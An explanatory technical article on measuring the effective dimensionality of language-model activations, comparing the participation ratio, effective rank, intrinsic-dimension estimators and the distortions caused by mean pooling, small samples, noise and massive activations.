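# Effective dimensionality of neural activations and the effect of mean pooling

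## What is the effective dimensionality of activations, and what is mean pooling?

The effective dimensionality of a neural network's activations is an estimate of how many independent directions the network's internal vectors use. A language model may compute vectors of 4,096 numbers each, but if many of those numbers rise and fall together, the vectors vary along far fewer than 4,096 independent directions. Mean pooling replaces all the vectors that a model computes for a text with their average. Researchers often pool activations before estimating their effective dimensionality, and the estimate can be far smaller for the averages than for the original vectors.

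### Hidden states and the data matrix

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

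Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, has 4,096 coordinates. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, used 31 of the model's layers. Across those layers, a 200-token text produces 6,200 hidden states, or about 25 million numbers.

Researchers usually pick one layer and stack its vectors into a data matrix, with one row per sample and one column per coordinate. A thousand texts of 200 tokens each make a matrix of 200,000 rows and 4,096 columns if each token counts as a sample, but only 1,000 rows if each text does.

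### The shape of a cloud

Each row of the matrix is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and the rows together form a cloud. The mean is the cloud's centre. The covariance matrix describes how the cloud spreads around that centre. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and every other entry holds the average product of two coordinates' deviations from their means, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. For M samples h₁, …, h_M with mean h̄, the matrix is

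C = (1/M) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ.

An example with two coordinates shows why the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix matter. Suppose two clouds of points each have variance 5 in both coordinates. In the first, the covariance between the coordinates is zero and the cloud is round. In the second, the covariance is 4.9, so the cloud is thin and its points lie close to a diagonal line. The coordinate variances are the same in both clouds, but the variances along their principal directions differ. The first principal direction is the line of greatest spread, and each further one is the line of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those before it. The variance along a principal direction is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, and the full list of eigenvalues is the covariance spectrum. The round cloud has eigenvalues 5 and 5, while the thin one has 9.9 along the diagonal and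 0.1 across it.

A strict count of directions would give 2 for both clouds, since 0.1 is not zero. Effective dimensionality instead gives weak directions less weight. The most common version, the participation ratio, is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It is 2 for the round cloud and about 1.02 for the thin one.

Effective dimensionality depends on the shape of a cloud of vectors and not on its size, so a tight cloud can have a high effective dimensionality. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found an example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 language models for metaphors on twelve topics and turned each answer into a vector. The answers about time had among the lowest total variance of the twelve sets, and 80.5 percent of them compared time to a river. Yet the same answers had the highest or nearly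 the highest participation ratio and effective rank, a related measure, because the small variation around the river answers was spread over many directions.

Likewise, when activations have thousands of coordinates, every coordinate can vary a good deal, but if most of them vary together, the activations use far fewer directions than there are coordinates. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured this in small language models with 768 coordinates, trained several times from different random starting points. In the runs that converged, the participation ratio of a layer's token vectors averaged between 98 and 107 over the first five layers, about an eighth of the number of coordinates.

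The participation ratio comes from the physics of vibrating solids. Bell and Dean (1970), in *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica*, computed how the atoms of a glass vibrate and found that the vibrations are generally less spread out than the wave-like vibrations of a perfect crystal. Physicists express this spread as the fraction of particles that take part in a vibration. Under the definition in *Boson peak in covalent network glasses* (2025), the fraction is 1 when all N particles move equally and 1/N when only one moves. Multiplying it by N gives the effective number of particles taking part. Neuroscientists count principal directions instead of particles. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, used the ratio to count the dimensions of neural activity in monkeys. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, apply it to the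 feed-forward networks of language models.

### Why researchers want the number

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's activations represent, and effective dimensionality bears on several of their practical decisions, including how large to make a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, or features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. If the activations occupy few directions, most of a large dictionary may go unused. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) compared dictionaries for different parts of Llama-3.1-8B and found more dead features, which almost never switch on, where the activations had a lower effective rank. These were the attention outputs of every layer and the feed-forward outputs of the last two layers. This is a correlation within one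 model. A dictionary can also usefully hold more features than the space has dimensions, so effective dimensionality is at best a rough guide to the right size.

Choosing the number of training examples is another such decision. A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025), for instance, mentions probes that distinguish harmful content from harmless. A probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights to learn. Hazenoot and colleagues had only 2,000 labelled sentences per topic, but their probes still classified about 94.5 percent of the sentences on environmental matters correctly. They used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so largely ignores directions in which the data hardly vary. The number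 of directions with appreciable variance is therefore a better guide than the number of coordinates to how much such a probe has to learn.

Effective dimensionality also matters for claims about how simple a model's representation of a subject is. The study that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined described metaphors about time as two clusters and illustrated them with a plot of the first two principal directions. In their own data, those two directions held only 25 to 41 percent of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and it took 60 to 110 directions to reach 90 percent.

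A low count can also be a sign that training went wrong. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the failed runs averaged 30 to 46 directions, and two of them fell to 2.2 and 1.1 at a single layer. These failed runs scored higher than every healthy run on the paper's interpretability measure, because a representation with little variety is easy to predict.

### One vector per text

A probe that judges whole texts needs one vector per text, and the model supplies one per token. A pooling rule closes the gap. Four are common:

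- Mean pooling averages the hidden states coordinate by coordinate. For n tokens with hidden states x₁, …, xₙ, the pooled vector is (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n.
- Last-token pooling keeps the hidden state of the final token and drops the others. In models whose attention reaches only backwards, the final token is the only one that can draw on the whole text.
- Some models, BERT among them, place a special classification token at the start of every text, and its hidden state serves as the summary.
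- Max pooling takes, for each coordinate, the largest value that any token has there. The result is often a vector that belongs to no token at all.

The main reason to pool is that texts differ in length. A text of 12 tokens and a text of 900 give matrices of different sizes, with no obvious way to subtract one from the other, but two pooled vectors always have the same number of coordinates. Pooling also saves memory. A 200-token text in Llama-3.1-8B takes 819,200 numbers per layer before pooling and 4,096 after it. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) lists low memory use and fast nearest-neighbour search among the likely reasons mean pooling is popular in text search and comparison. Methods that keep every token vector and match two texts' lists of vectors against each other need more computation. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes mean pooling as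 the default in DNA models too, where a gene can run to thousands of positions.

No pooling rule is best for every task. Hazenoot and colleagues compared last-token, mean and max pooling, and their most accurate probe used the last token for environmental sentences and max pooling for sentences about corporate governance. The choice can also change what a layer appears to contain. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested whether a probe could recover a concept from the hidden states of a model instructed not to mention it. The concept's trace appeared briefly in the early layers with last-token pooling, but stayed strong through nearly all the layers with mean pooling.

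### A count belongs to a set of vectors

Unlike its width, a layer's effective dimensionality depends on the samples used to compute the covariance matrix, so two sets of samples from the same layer can give different values.

In neuroscience, Gao and colleagues re-examined motor cortex recordings from two monkeys that reached for targets in eight directions. The participation ratio was 7.1 for 109 neurons in one monkey and 4.6 for 42 neurons in the other. Their theory sets an upper limit on the participation ratio based on the duration of the reaches, the range of angles and how smoothly activity changes across both. For these monkeys, the limits were 10.5 and 8.6. If the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, even recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in the motor cortex would not raise the participation ratio above those limits, and only a richer task could do so. Surya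 Ganguli, one of the paper's authors, says in the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* that dimensionality depends on the complexity of the task as well as on how the brain encodes it. These participation ratios also involve averaging, since they describe firing rates averaged over repeated reaches.

For language models, choosing samples includes choosing between tokens and texts. In the two-dimensional picture, the tokens of every text might scatter widely up and down in much the same way, while the texts differ only in how far left or right they sit. The cloud of all tokens can then be round. Averaging the tokens within each text cancels most of the up-and-down scatter, so the cloud of averages is a thin horizontal streak. The participation ratio is then near 2 for the tokens and near 1 for the averages, even though the model, layer and texts are the same. Both values are correct,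 but the first describes how hidden states vary and the second describes how texts differ in their means, so it is a mistake to report one as the other.

### Other meanings of "collapse"

Pooling collapse is the fall in measured effective dimensionality when text averages take the place of token vectors. It happens in the researcher's analysis, after the model has finished its computation. The same literature uses "collapse" for several other things:

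- *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* means by it that the vectors that attention produces already occupy few directions, before anyone averages over a text.
- Neural collapse, which *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documented in classifiers, is the convergence of the last-layer vectors of each class on their class mean late in training.
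- Rank collapse, or over-smoothing, is the growing likeness of a text's tokens from layer to layer, which *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces to repeated mixing by attention.

Hara and colleagues use "collapse" in another sense, which concerns pooling but not the number of directions. In their "second-order collapse", two texts have token clouds of different shapes but nearly the same average, so their pooled vectors no longer distinguish them.

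## How does the participation ratio count dimensions, and how do other measures differ?

For a covariance matrix C with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N, the formula for the participation ratio (PR) is

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ² = (tr C)² / tr(C²).

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second form gives the PR without computing eigenvalues, since tr C is the total variance and tr(C²) is the sum of the squared entries of C. For the thin two-dimensional cloud described earlier, the total variance is 10 and the squared entries add up to 25 + 25 + 24.01 + 24.01 = 98.02, so the PR is 10²/98.02 ≈ 1.02, the same value we got from the eigenvalues.

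### What the participation ratio counts

Let pᵢ be the share of the total variance along principal direction i. The participation ratio (PR) is 1/Σᵢ pᵢ². The sum Σᵢ pᵢ² is the probability of getting the same direction twice in two independent random draws, where the chance of drawing each direction equals its share of the variance. When D directions share the variance equally, this probability is 1/D, so the PR is D.

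*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes the participation ratio (PR) as a number of equally active dimensions. The PR is N when all N directions have the same variance and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. A PR of 20 means the variance is as concentrated as it would be if 20 directions shared it equally. The spectrum need not have 20 strong directions or a visible gap after the twentieth.

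The PR also equals r/(1 + s²/μ²), where r is the rank (the number of non-zero eigenvalues) and μ and s² are the mean and variance of the non-zero eigenvalues. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) describes the measure as the rank with a penalty for unevenness among these eigenvalues.

Rank is of little use for activations because even the faintest variation along a direction adds 1 to it. Chun and colleagues prefer the PR for this reason. Ten eigenvalues of 1 give a rank and a PR of 10. Adding an eleventh eigenvalue of 0.01 raises the rank to 11 but the PR only to 10.02.

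Rotating the data or multiplying all of it by a constant a leaves the PR unchanged. Multiplying by a scales every eigenvalue by a², so the numerator and denominator of the PR both scale by a⁴. Rescaling only one coordinate can change the PR. For example, two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1 have a PR of 2, but multiplying one of them by 10 raises its variance to 100 and lowers the PR to 1.02. Researchers who standardize each coordinate before the analysis can therefore get a different count from those who do not.

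The PR also gives a rough idea of how much variance the leading directions hold. If the PR is 50, the 50 strongest directions typically hold 70 to 80 percent of the variance, according to Gao and colleagues (cited by Chun and colleagues). This is an empirical pattern, so there are exceptions. For example, one eigenvalue of 10 followed by a thousand of 0.01 gives a PR of about 4, but the four strongest directions hold only half the variance.

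### One spectrum, five counts

Consider a cloud whose covariance eigenvalues are 10, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. They add up to 20, so the shares of variance are 0.5, 0.25 and five times 0.05. Common measures give five different counts:

| Measure | Formula | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest-eigenvalue ratio, or stable rank | Σλ/λ_max | 2 | How far does the strongest direction dominate? |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σp² | 3.08 | Over how many equal directions would the variance be this concentrated? |
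| Effective rank | exp(−Σ p ln p) | 4.23 | How widely is the variance spread, if weak directions count for more? |
| 90 percent threshold | smallest k whose top k shares reach 0.9 | 5 | How many directions must a compressed copy keep to lose at most a tenth of the variance? |
| Rank | number of λ above zero | 7 | In how many directions is there any variance at all? |

Effective rank comes from signal processing, where some algorithms adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. This is hard to do directly because rank changes in whole steps. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) proposed a real-valued version of rank, defined as the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread, and the exponential converts it to a count, so D equal shares give exactly D.

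Apart from the 90 percent threshold, all the measures in the table belong to one family. The Rényi entropies generalize Shannon's with a number α, the order, and their exponentials are

R_α = (Σᵢ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)).

At order 0, every non-zero share contributes 1 to the sum, so R₀ is the rank. As α approaches 1, the expression approaches the effective rank. At order 2, it is the PR. As α grows without limit, only the largest share matters, which gives the largest-eigenvalue ratio.

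The higher the order α, the less weak directions count relative to strong ones. In the example, the strongest direction has ten times the variance of a weak one, but at order 2 it contributes a hundred times as much to the sum (0.25 against 0.0025). For any spectrum, R_α never increases with α. The PR therefore never exceeds the effective rank, a result that *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives from Jensen's inequality. The two match when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

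A long tail of weak directions makes the measures differ much more. Suppose the cloud above has a hundred additional directions with an eigenvalue of 0.05 each, so that together they hold a fifth of the new total. The largest-eigenvalue ratio rises from 2 to 2.5, the PR from 3.08 to 4.80, the effective rank from 4.23 to 13.1, the 90 percent threshold from 5 to 57, and the rank from 7 to 107.

Whether the tail should count depends on the purpose. *BenchScope* (2026) applies the PR to tables of benchmark scores to count the separate abilities they measure. It uses the PR rather than effective rank because an inflated count would make a test suite look broader than it is. A researcher looking for faint but real features in activations would worry instead that the measure will miss them. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) reports both measures, calling effective rank (order 1) "soft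 rank" and the PR (order 2) "hard rank", and also uses the difference between them as a measurement. A large difference indicates a few dominant directions and a long tail of weaker ones.

The variance threshold has a plain meaning for compression, but someone has to choose the percentage. For the original seven eigenvalues, reaching 80 percent takes three directions, 90 percent takes five, 95 percent takes six and 99 percent takes all seven. The choice matters as much in real data. Schaeffer and colleagues needed 60 to 110 directions to reach 90 percent of the variance in the metaphor embeddings, and 113 to 189 to reach 95 percent.

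### The same name for different formulas

Papers do not use these names consistently, and the differences are large enough to spoil a comparison. On the seven-eigenvalue spectrum:

- "Effective rank" is 4.23 under Roy and Vetterli's entropy formula. *Differential Functionalism* uses the name for the PR, which is 3.08. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses it for the number of directions that hold 95 percent of the variance, which is 6.
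- "Stable rank" usually means the sum of a matrix's squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value, the formula that *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) applies to weight matrices. For a centred data matrix this is the largest-eigenvalue ratio, 2. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) puts the covariance matrix into the same formula, which squares every eigenvalue and gives 1.3.

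The result also depends on whether a measure uses covariance eigenvalues or the singular values of the data. The singular values of a centred data matrix are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, which are the standard deviations along the principal directions. Roy and Vetterli define effective rank from the singular values of a matrix. It is 4.23 for the covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues, but 6.16 for the data matrix, because taking square roots makes the spectrum more even. The PR likewise rises from 3.08 to 5.41 when computed from the unsquared singular values of the data matrix.

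*Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) avoids this by squaring the singular values of weight matrices before computing their PR. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) can use singular values unsquared because they come from a cross-covariance matrix, which records how the outputs of two networks vary together, and are already on the scale of variances. The resulting PR counts directions that the two networks share.

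### Forty or two thousand directions

The measures can differ much more in a trained model than in a spectrum of seven numbers. Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, trained a single-layer recurrent model with 130 million parameters that rewrites one vector of 2,496 coordinates at every token. For about 16,000 of these state vectors, the stable rank was 40 and the PR was 398. It took 1,131 directions to reach 90 percent of the variance and 2,099 to reach 99 percent.

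These are 1.6, 16, 45 and 84 percent of the width. One could call the state highly compressed based on the stable rank alone, or say that it uses nearly its full width based on the 99 percent threshold alone. Wang takes the second view, that the state is high-rank and has not collapsed onto a small subspace.

Wang does not define stable rank or the PR, but the figures are compatible if stable rank has its usual meaning, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. The strongest direction then holds 1/40 of the variance, or 2.5 percent, and the square of that share makes up about a quarter of Σp². Removing this direction and leaving the others unchanged would raise the PR from 398 to about 504.

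The figures also imply that Wang subtracted the mean before computing the spectrum. The mean state has length of about 107, while a typical state has length 132. Without the subtraction, the direction of the mean would account for at least 65 percent of the total, and the stable rank would be below 2. Papers can also differ in which mean they subtract. Chun and colleagues subtract each neuron's mean over all stimuli, as is usual, and call the result "task dimensionality". Subtracting each stimulus's mean over all neurons gives "neuron dimensionality", which generally has a different value.

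### Intrinsic dimension

Every measure so far is computed from the covariance matrix and counts straight directions. Intrinsic dimension instead counts the coordinates needed to locate a point within the set of activations, even if that set is curved.

A curve can have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio (PR) of 100. Let t be uniform between 0 and 2π, and let the coordinates of a point be cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 50t and sin 50t. The intrinsic dimension is 1 because t alone fixes the position. But the curve keeps turning into new directions. Each of the 100 coordinates has variance 1/2 and no two are correlated, so the covariance matrix has 100 equal eigenvalues and the PR is exactly 100. A straight line also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its PR is 1.

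The most common estimator for neural networks is TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours", which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. For each point, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest.
2. Compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
3. Sort the N ratios from smallest to largest, and assign to the i-th one the fraction F = i/N.
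4. Plot −log(1 − F) against log μ.
5. Fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension d.

The method uses the way volume grows with distance. In d dimensions, a ball with μ times the radius has μ^d times the volume. If points lie evenly around a given point, the chance that its second-nearest neighbour is more than μ times as far away as its nearest is μ^(−d). Half the ratios of these two distances therefore exceed 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and only 1.07 in ten dimensions. Local density doesn't affect the ratio, because both distances halve where points are packed twice as closely. The density only has to be roughly constant out to the second-nearest neighbour.

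Facco and colleagues tested the method on sets of 2,500 points. The estimate was 2.01 for a Swiss roll, which is a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and 14.09 for a uniform 14-dimensional cube. It was only 6.05 for a 20-dimensional set with many extreme outliers, because a few huge ratios flattened the fitted line. Dropping the largest 10 percent of the ratios raised the last estimate to 22.16 and hardly changed the others, so they made this their standard procedure.

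High dimensions are difficult for the method even without outliers. The average ratio is d/(d − 1), which is about 1.01 at dimension 100, so small errors matter a great deal. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* that estimates in that range are best taken as lower bounds.

Noise causes a different problem, because TwoNN depends on the smallest distances in the data, where noise has the largest effect. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise along 20 other directions. In subsets of about 1,000 points, the estimate settled at 2, the dimension of the plane. In larger subsets, neighbours were closer together, so noise made up more of the distance between them and the estimate rose.

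Thinning the data widens the neighbourhoods but discards most of the points. GRIDE, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, keeps all the points and uses more distant neighbours instead. For each point, it divides the distance to neighbour n₂ by the distance to neighbour n₁. TwoNN is the case where n₂ = 2 and n₁ = 1. A known formula gives the probability of each ratio for a given dimension, and a numerical search finds the dimension that makes the observed ratios most likely.

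Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, compared TwoNN and GRIDE on 5,000 points along a noisy spiral in three dimensions. A single number generated each point before noise was added, so the true dimension was 1. TwoNN gave 2.99 on the full data and 1.71 on a thousandth of it (five points), with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 4.37 for the smaller sample. GRIDE gave 3.01 using the 2nd and 4th nearest neighbours, 2.70 using the 100th and 200th, 1.56 using the 250th and 500th, and 0.997 using the 750th and 1,500th. The last pair requires a neighbourhood containing almost a third of the data, and GRIDE assumes that density is roughly constant throughout it. Reporting the estimate at several scales is safer than choosing one.

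In language models, researchers often apply TwoNN to one vector per text. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) uses the final token's hidden state at each layer of models such as Llama-3-8B, with 5,000 texts per dataset to keep the estimate stable. The resulting intrinsic dimensions describe how the final token's state varies from text to text. A PR for all the tokens would use a different formula and a different set of vectors.

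Intrinsic dimension can also exceed the PR. A cloud with variances 100, 1, 1, 1 and 1 along five directions has an intrinsic dimension of 5 and a PR of 1.08. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found the same ordering in TabPFNv2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Averaged over 49 datasets, the first block's output had an effective rank of 40.4, a PR of 2.5 and a TwoNN estimate of 4.6. A few dominant directions and a long tail of weak ones would produce this pattern.

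The measures differed even in the direction of change. From that block to the next, the PR fell from 2.5 to 1.9, the effective rank rose slightly to 42.0, and the TwoNN estimate nearly doubled to 8.8. Depending on which single measure it used, a paper could report that the second block compresses the data, leaves it about the same or expands it.

### Coordinate magnitudes instead of eigenvalues

Some papers apply the PR formula to numbers that are not eigenvalues. In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to the absolute values of the coordinates of the vector that specifies what an image generator should draw, computing (Σ|cᵢ|)²/Σcᵢ². For REPA, one of the image models they studied, the result was 17.7, or about 1.5 percent of the vector's 1,152 coordinates.

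This measure counts the coordinates that carry most of one vector's magnitude. It doesn't measure how many directions a set of vectors varies along, and its value depends on the choice of axes. For example, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 4, but rotating it onto the first axis gives (2, 0, 0, 0), which scores 1. Rotation doesn't change the covariance PR of a set of vectors.

The coordinate count is still useful for deciding which coordinates a model can do without, because it is tied to the model's actual axes. When Pham and colleagues set the 448 smallest coordinates to zero at every step of image generation, a standard error score for image quality rose only slightly, from 7.17 to 7.21.

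Their results for X-MDPT, which generates pictures of people in a given pose, show how much this count can differ from effective dimensionality. X-MDPT had the highest coordinate count of the eight models they studied, at 496 out of 1,024. Yet its vectors for different inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means identical directions. Nearly all of each vector was common to every input, and a covariance PR would exclude that common part because it is computed after subtracting the mean.

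## When does a measured dimensionality mislead?

The participation ratio (PR) can be computed exactly from a known covariance matrix, but researchers have to estimate that matrix from a limited set of hidden states. A small sample lowers the PR, and noise tends to raise it. A few very large activation values can reduce it almost to 1, and the choice of words or texts can raise or lower it. All of these effects can occur before mean pooling.

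### Too few samples

After centring, P vectors span at most P − 1 directions, so their PR cannot exceed P − 1, however many coordinates they have. The bias begins well below that ceiling. Chun and colleagues found that the PR computed directly from a sample, PR_naive, approximately follows

E[1/PR_naive] ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ.

Here P is the number of samples, Q is the number of neurons sampled from a larger population, γ is the true PR, and E is the average over random samples. The reciprocals of P, Q and γ add, so the smallest of the three has the most influence.

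The Q term matters in neuroscience because electrodes record from only a fraction of the neurons. A researcher with access to a language model can read every coordinate of a hidden state, so only the P term matters. A true PR of 200 would then be measured as about 100 from 200 samples, 167 from 1,000 and 199.6 from 100,000.

The 1/P term comes from comparing vectors with themselves. For centred vectors h₁, …, h_P, the denominator of the PR is

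tr(C²) = (1/P²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (hᵢ · hⱼ)².

The dot product of two different vectors is small on average if the data spread over many directions. But P of the P² pairs consist of a vector and itself, and their dot product is the vector's squared length, which is large whatever the dimensionality. If every vector has length L, these self-pairs add L⁴/P to the denominator of PR. The numerator is L⁴, so they add 1/P to 1/PR.

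The law assumes that the samples are independent, that P, Q and γ are large, that the full matrix is centred, and that its rows have similar lengths, as do its columns. Hidden states often violate these conditions. Unequal lengths make the bias worse, because the self-pairs contain the fourth power of the length. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so 200,000 tokens from 1,000 texts provide less information than 200,000 independent samples. The law is therefore better for judging whether a sample is large enough than for correcting a published estimate.

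Chun and colleagues propose a correction that leaves out self-pairs and averages only over distinct samples, in both the numerator and the denominator. Centring complicates this because the mean comes from the same samples. Their full formula has terms that involve four different samples, so it needs at least four. When the neurons are also a sample, the same rule applies to them. The method does not require equal lengths or a particular distribution, but a small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

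The first test of the corrected estimate used artificial data with a true participation ratio (PR) of 50. Each entry of the data matrix was the dot product of two random 50-dimensional vectors, one for the stimulus and one for the neuron, plus slight noise. With 200 stimuli and 100 neurons, the scaling law predicts an uncorrected PR of about 29. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of stimulus and neuron counts, and was slightly off only when one of the counts was very small. On recordings from the visual areas of mice, macaques and humans, it also changed less with sample size than the alternatives did.

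The test on a language model used the final token's hidden state in Llama 3 for 483 sentences in each of nine languages, with a PR computed for each language and then averaged over the nine. Correcting for sampled neurons made almost no difference, as expected with all 4,096 coordinates present. Correcting for sampled sentences kept the estimate nearly constant as more sentences were discarded. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected PR was far too low. It still rose towards the middle layers and then fell, as the corrected PR did, but it missed finer differences between layers. Because the true value for Llama 3 is unknown, the test shows that the corrected estimate is stable but not that it is right.

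An uncorrected PR can still support a comparison if the sample sizes match. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) compared the final prompt token's hidden states under three kinds of prompt, with 200 items for each combination of model, benchmark and prompt. With 200 items, no PR could exceed 199, although the hidden states have thousands of coordinates. When Vera recomputed the values on random subsets of 25 to 200 items, the main differences between prompts kept the same pattern. TwoNN and another neighbour-based estimator gave the same direction for the strongest shifts.

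This is decent evidence for the ordering but much weaker evidence for the size of the differences. By the scaling law, true dimensionalities of 100 and 400 come out as 67 and 133 when measured on 200 samples, so a fourfold difference shrinks to a twofold one. Unequal sample sizes can even reverse the order. For example, a true dimensionality of 400 comes out as 80 when measured on 100 samples, while a true dimensionality of 100 comes out as 99 when measured on 10,000.

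### Noise that looks like extra dimensions

Noise that adds the same small variance in every direction raises the PR, because it adds variance in directions where the signal has none. Suppose a set of 768-dimensional vectors has variance 1 in each of 20 directions and none elsewhere, so its PR is 20. Adding noise with variance 0.01 in every direction raises the PR to 37.

It is not obvious what counts as noise in a language model, since running it twice on the same text gives the same hidden states apart from rounding. Noise enters when researchers want a typical vector and have to estimate it. In *Through the Looking Glass*, each row of the data matrix stands for one vocabulary token and holds the average of that token's state over a number of contexts. With c contexts, the average keeps some of the variation between contexts, and the measured covariance is approximately

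C_measured ≈ C_true + (σ²/c) I,

where σ² is the variance of a token's state across contexts and I is the identity matrix, which stands for equal variance in every direction.

This error is hard to ignore because the added variance, σ², differed by a factor of seven hundred among the eight training runs in the study. Better models adjust a token's state more to its context, so they have more of this noise and need larger corrections. According to the same appendix, sampling error also makes the estimated eigenvalues more uneven than the true ones, which lowers the PR, most severely in the runs where the true PR is highest. The two errors have opposite effects on the PR, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

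The remedy, split-half estimation, works as follows:

1. Divide the contexts into two halves that do not overlap.
2. Average each token's state within each half. This gives two data matrices with the same rows, and both need centring.
3. Compute the cross-covariance between the coordinates of the two matrices.
4. Average the cross-covariance with its transpose, so that its eigenvalues are real numbers, and compute the PR from those eigenvalues.

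When the contexts are split into two halves, the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so their products average to zero in the cross-covariance, while the signal common to both halves remains. In *Through the Looking Glass*, this procedure changed every run's participation ratio by less than 1, so the noise had little effect there. But splitting the contexts doesn't add rows, so it doesn't remove the bias that comes from having few of them. Without noise, the two matrices would be identical, and their cross-covariance would be the ordinary covariance with the same bias.

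Chun and colleagues handle both problems at once by taking two recordings of the same neurons responding to the same stimuli. In every product, they use one factor from each recording, again with distinct indices. For a language model, a second recording of the same text would be identical to the first, so the two recordings have to be averages over different contexts, and researchers must decide which variation to treat as noise. This averaging would remove the signal for someone studying how context changes a word's activations.

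Split halves are useful for other geometric measurements too. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, separated a word's representation into a part for the word itself, a part for its grammatical class and a part specific to the combination, such as "walk" used as a verb. Noise makes the squared length of an estimated vector positive even when the true vector is zero, so they measured each part by the dot product of its estimates from two halves of the contexts. This product averages zero when only noise is present. They redrew the split two hundred times to get an interval. In tests on parts whose true size was zero, the method falsely detected an effect about 5 percent of the time, the intended error rate.

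A low PR can also be accurate and still mislead people about the model. In the failed training runs in *Through the Looking Glass*, where PR fell as low as 1.1 at one layer, the activations really had lost most of their variety. Yet these runs had interpretability scores of 40.7 to 49.2 percent, higher than the good runs' 33.6 to 38.4 percent. The score measures how well a unit's weights identify the eight tokens that drive it most strongly. Including even one failed run would have shrunk the study's reported gap by about a third. Its author, Mark Oskin, therefore sorted the runs by how well they predicted text before computing interpretability scores.

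Another measure in the same study is how strongly each unit responds to its best single name. A nearly one-dimensional model had the highest score, 16.9 times the level expected by chance, but its 1,536 units had only nine different names among them.

### A few enormous values

Massive activations concentrate a lot of variance in one or two directions, unlike noise, which spreads a little over many. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as a few extreme, nearly constant values in fixed coordinates, mostly on the first token or on delimiters. They serve as a built-in bias for attention. Many attention heads put most of their weight on an uninformative early token, which researchers call an attention sink, and massive activations help distinguish that token. According to earlier work that the paper summarizes, models with explicit learnable bias parameters do not develop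 massive activations.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced where the very large values come from. In the language model Qwen3-4B, the first token's hidden state is about as large as the others until layer 7. In that layer, RMSNorm, which rescales each vector and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, amplifies the first token much more than the rest. The feed-forward network that follows enlarges it again. Residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, then carry the large values through the later layers. In such layers, the affected token's hidden state can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the others.

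Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so its first token can be any word. But once the massive activation has formed, the first token's state points in almost the same direction for different inputs. The variance it adds therefore comes from the difference between first tokens and other tokens, and has little to do with what a text is about.

The effect on the PR is easy to calculate. Take a cloud of tokens with variance 1 in each of 500 directions, which has a PR of 500. Now let one token in 100 have the value 1,000 in a further direction, where all other tokens have 0. The variance in that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. The PR is

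(500 + 9,900)² / (500 + 9,900²) ≈ 1.10.

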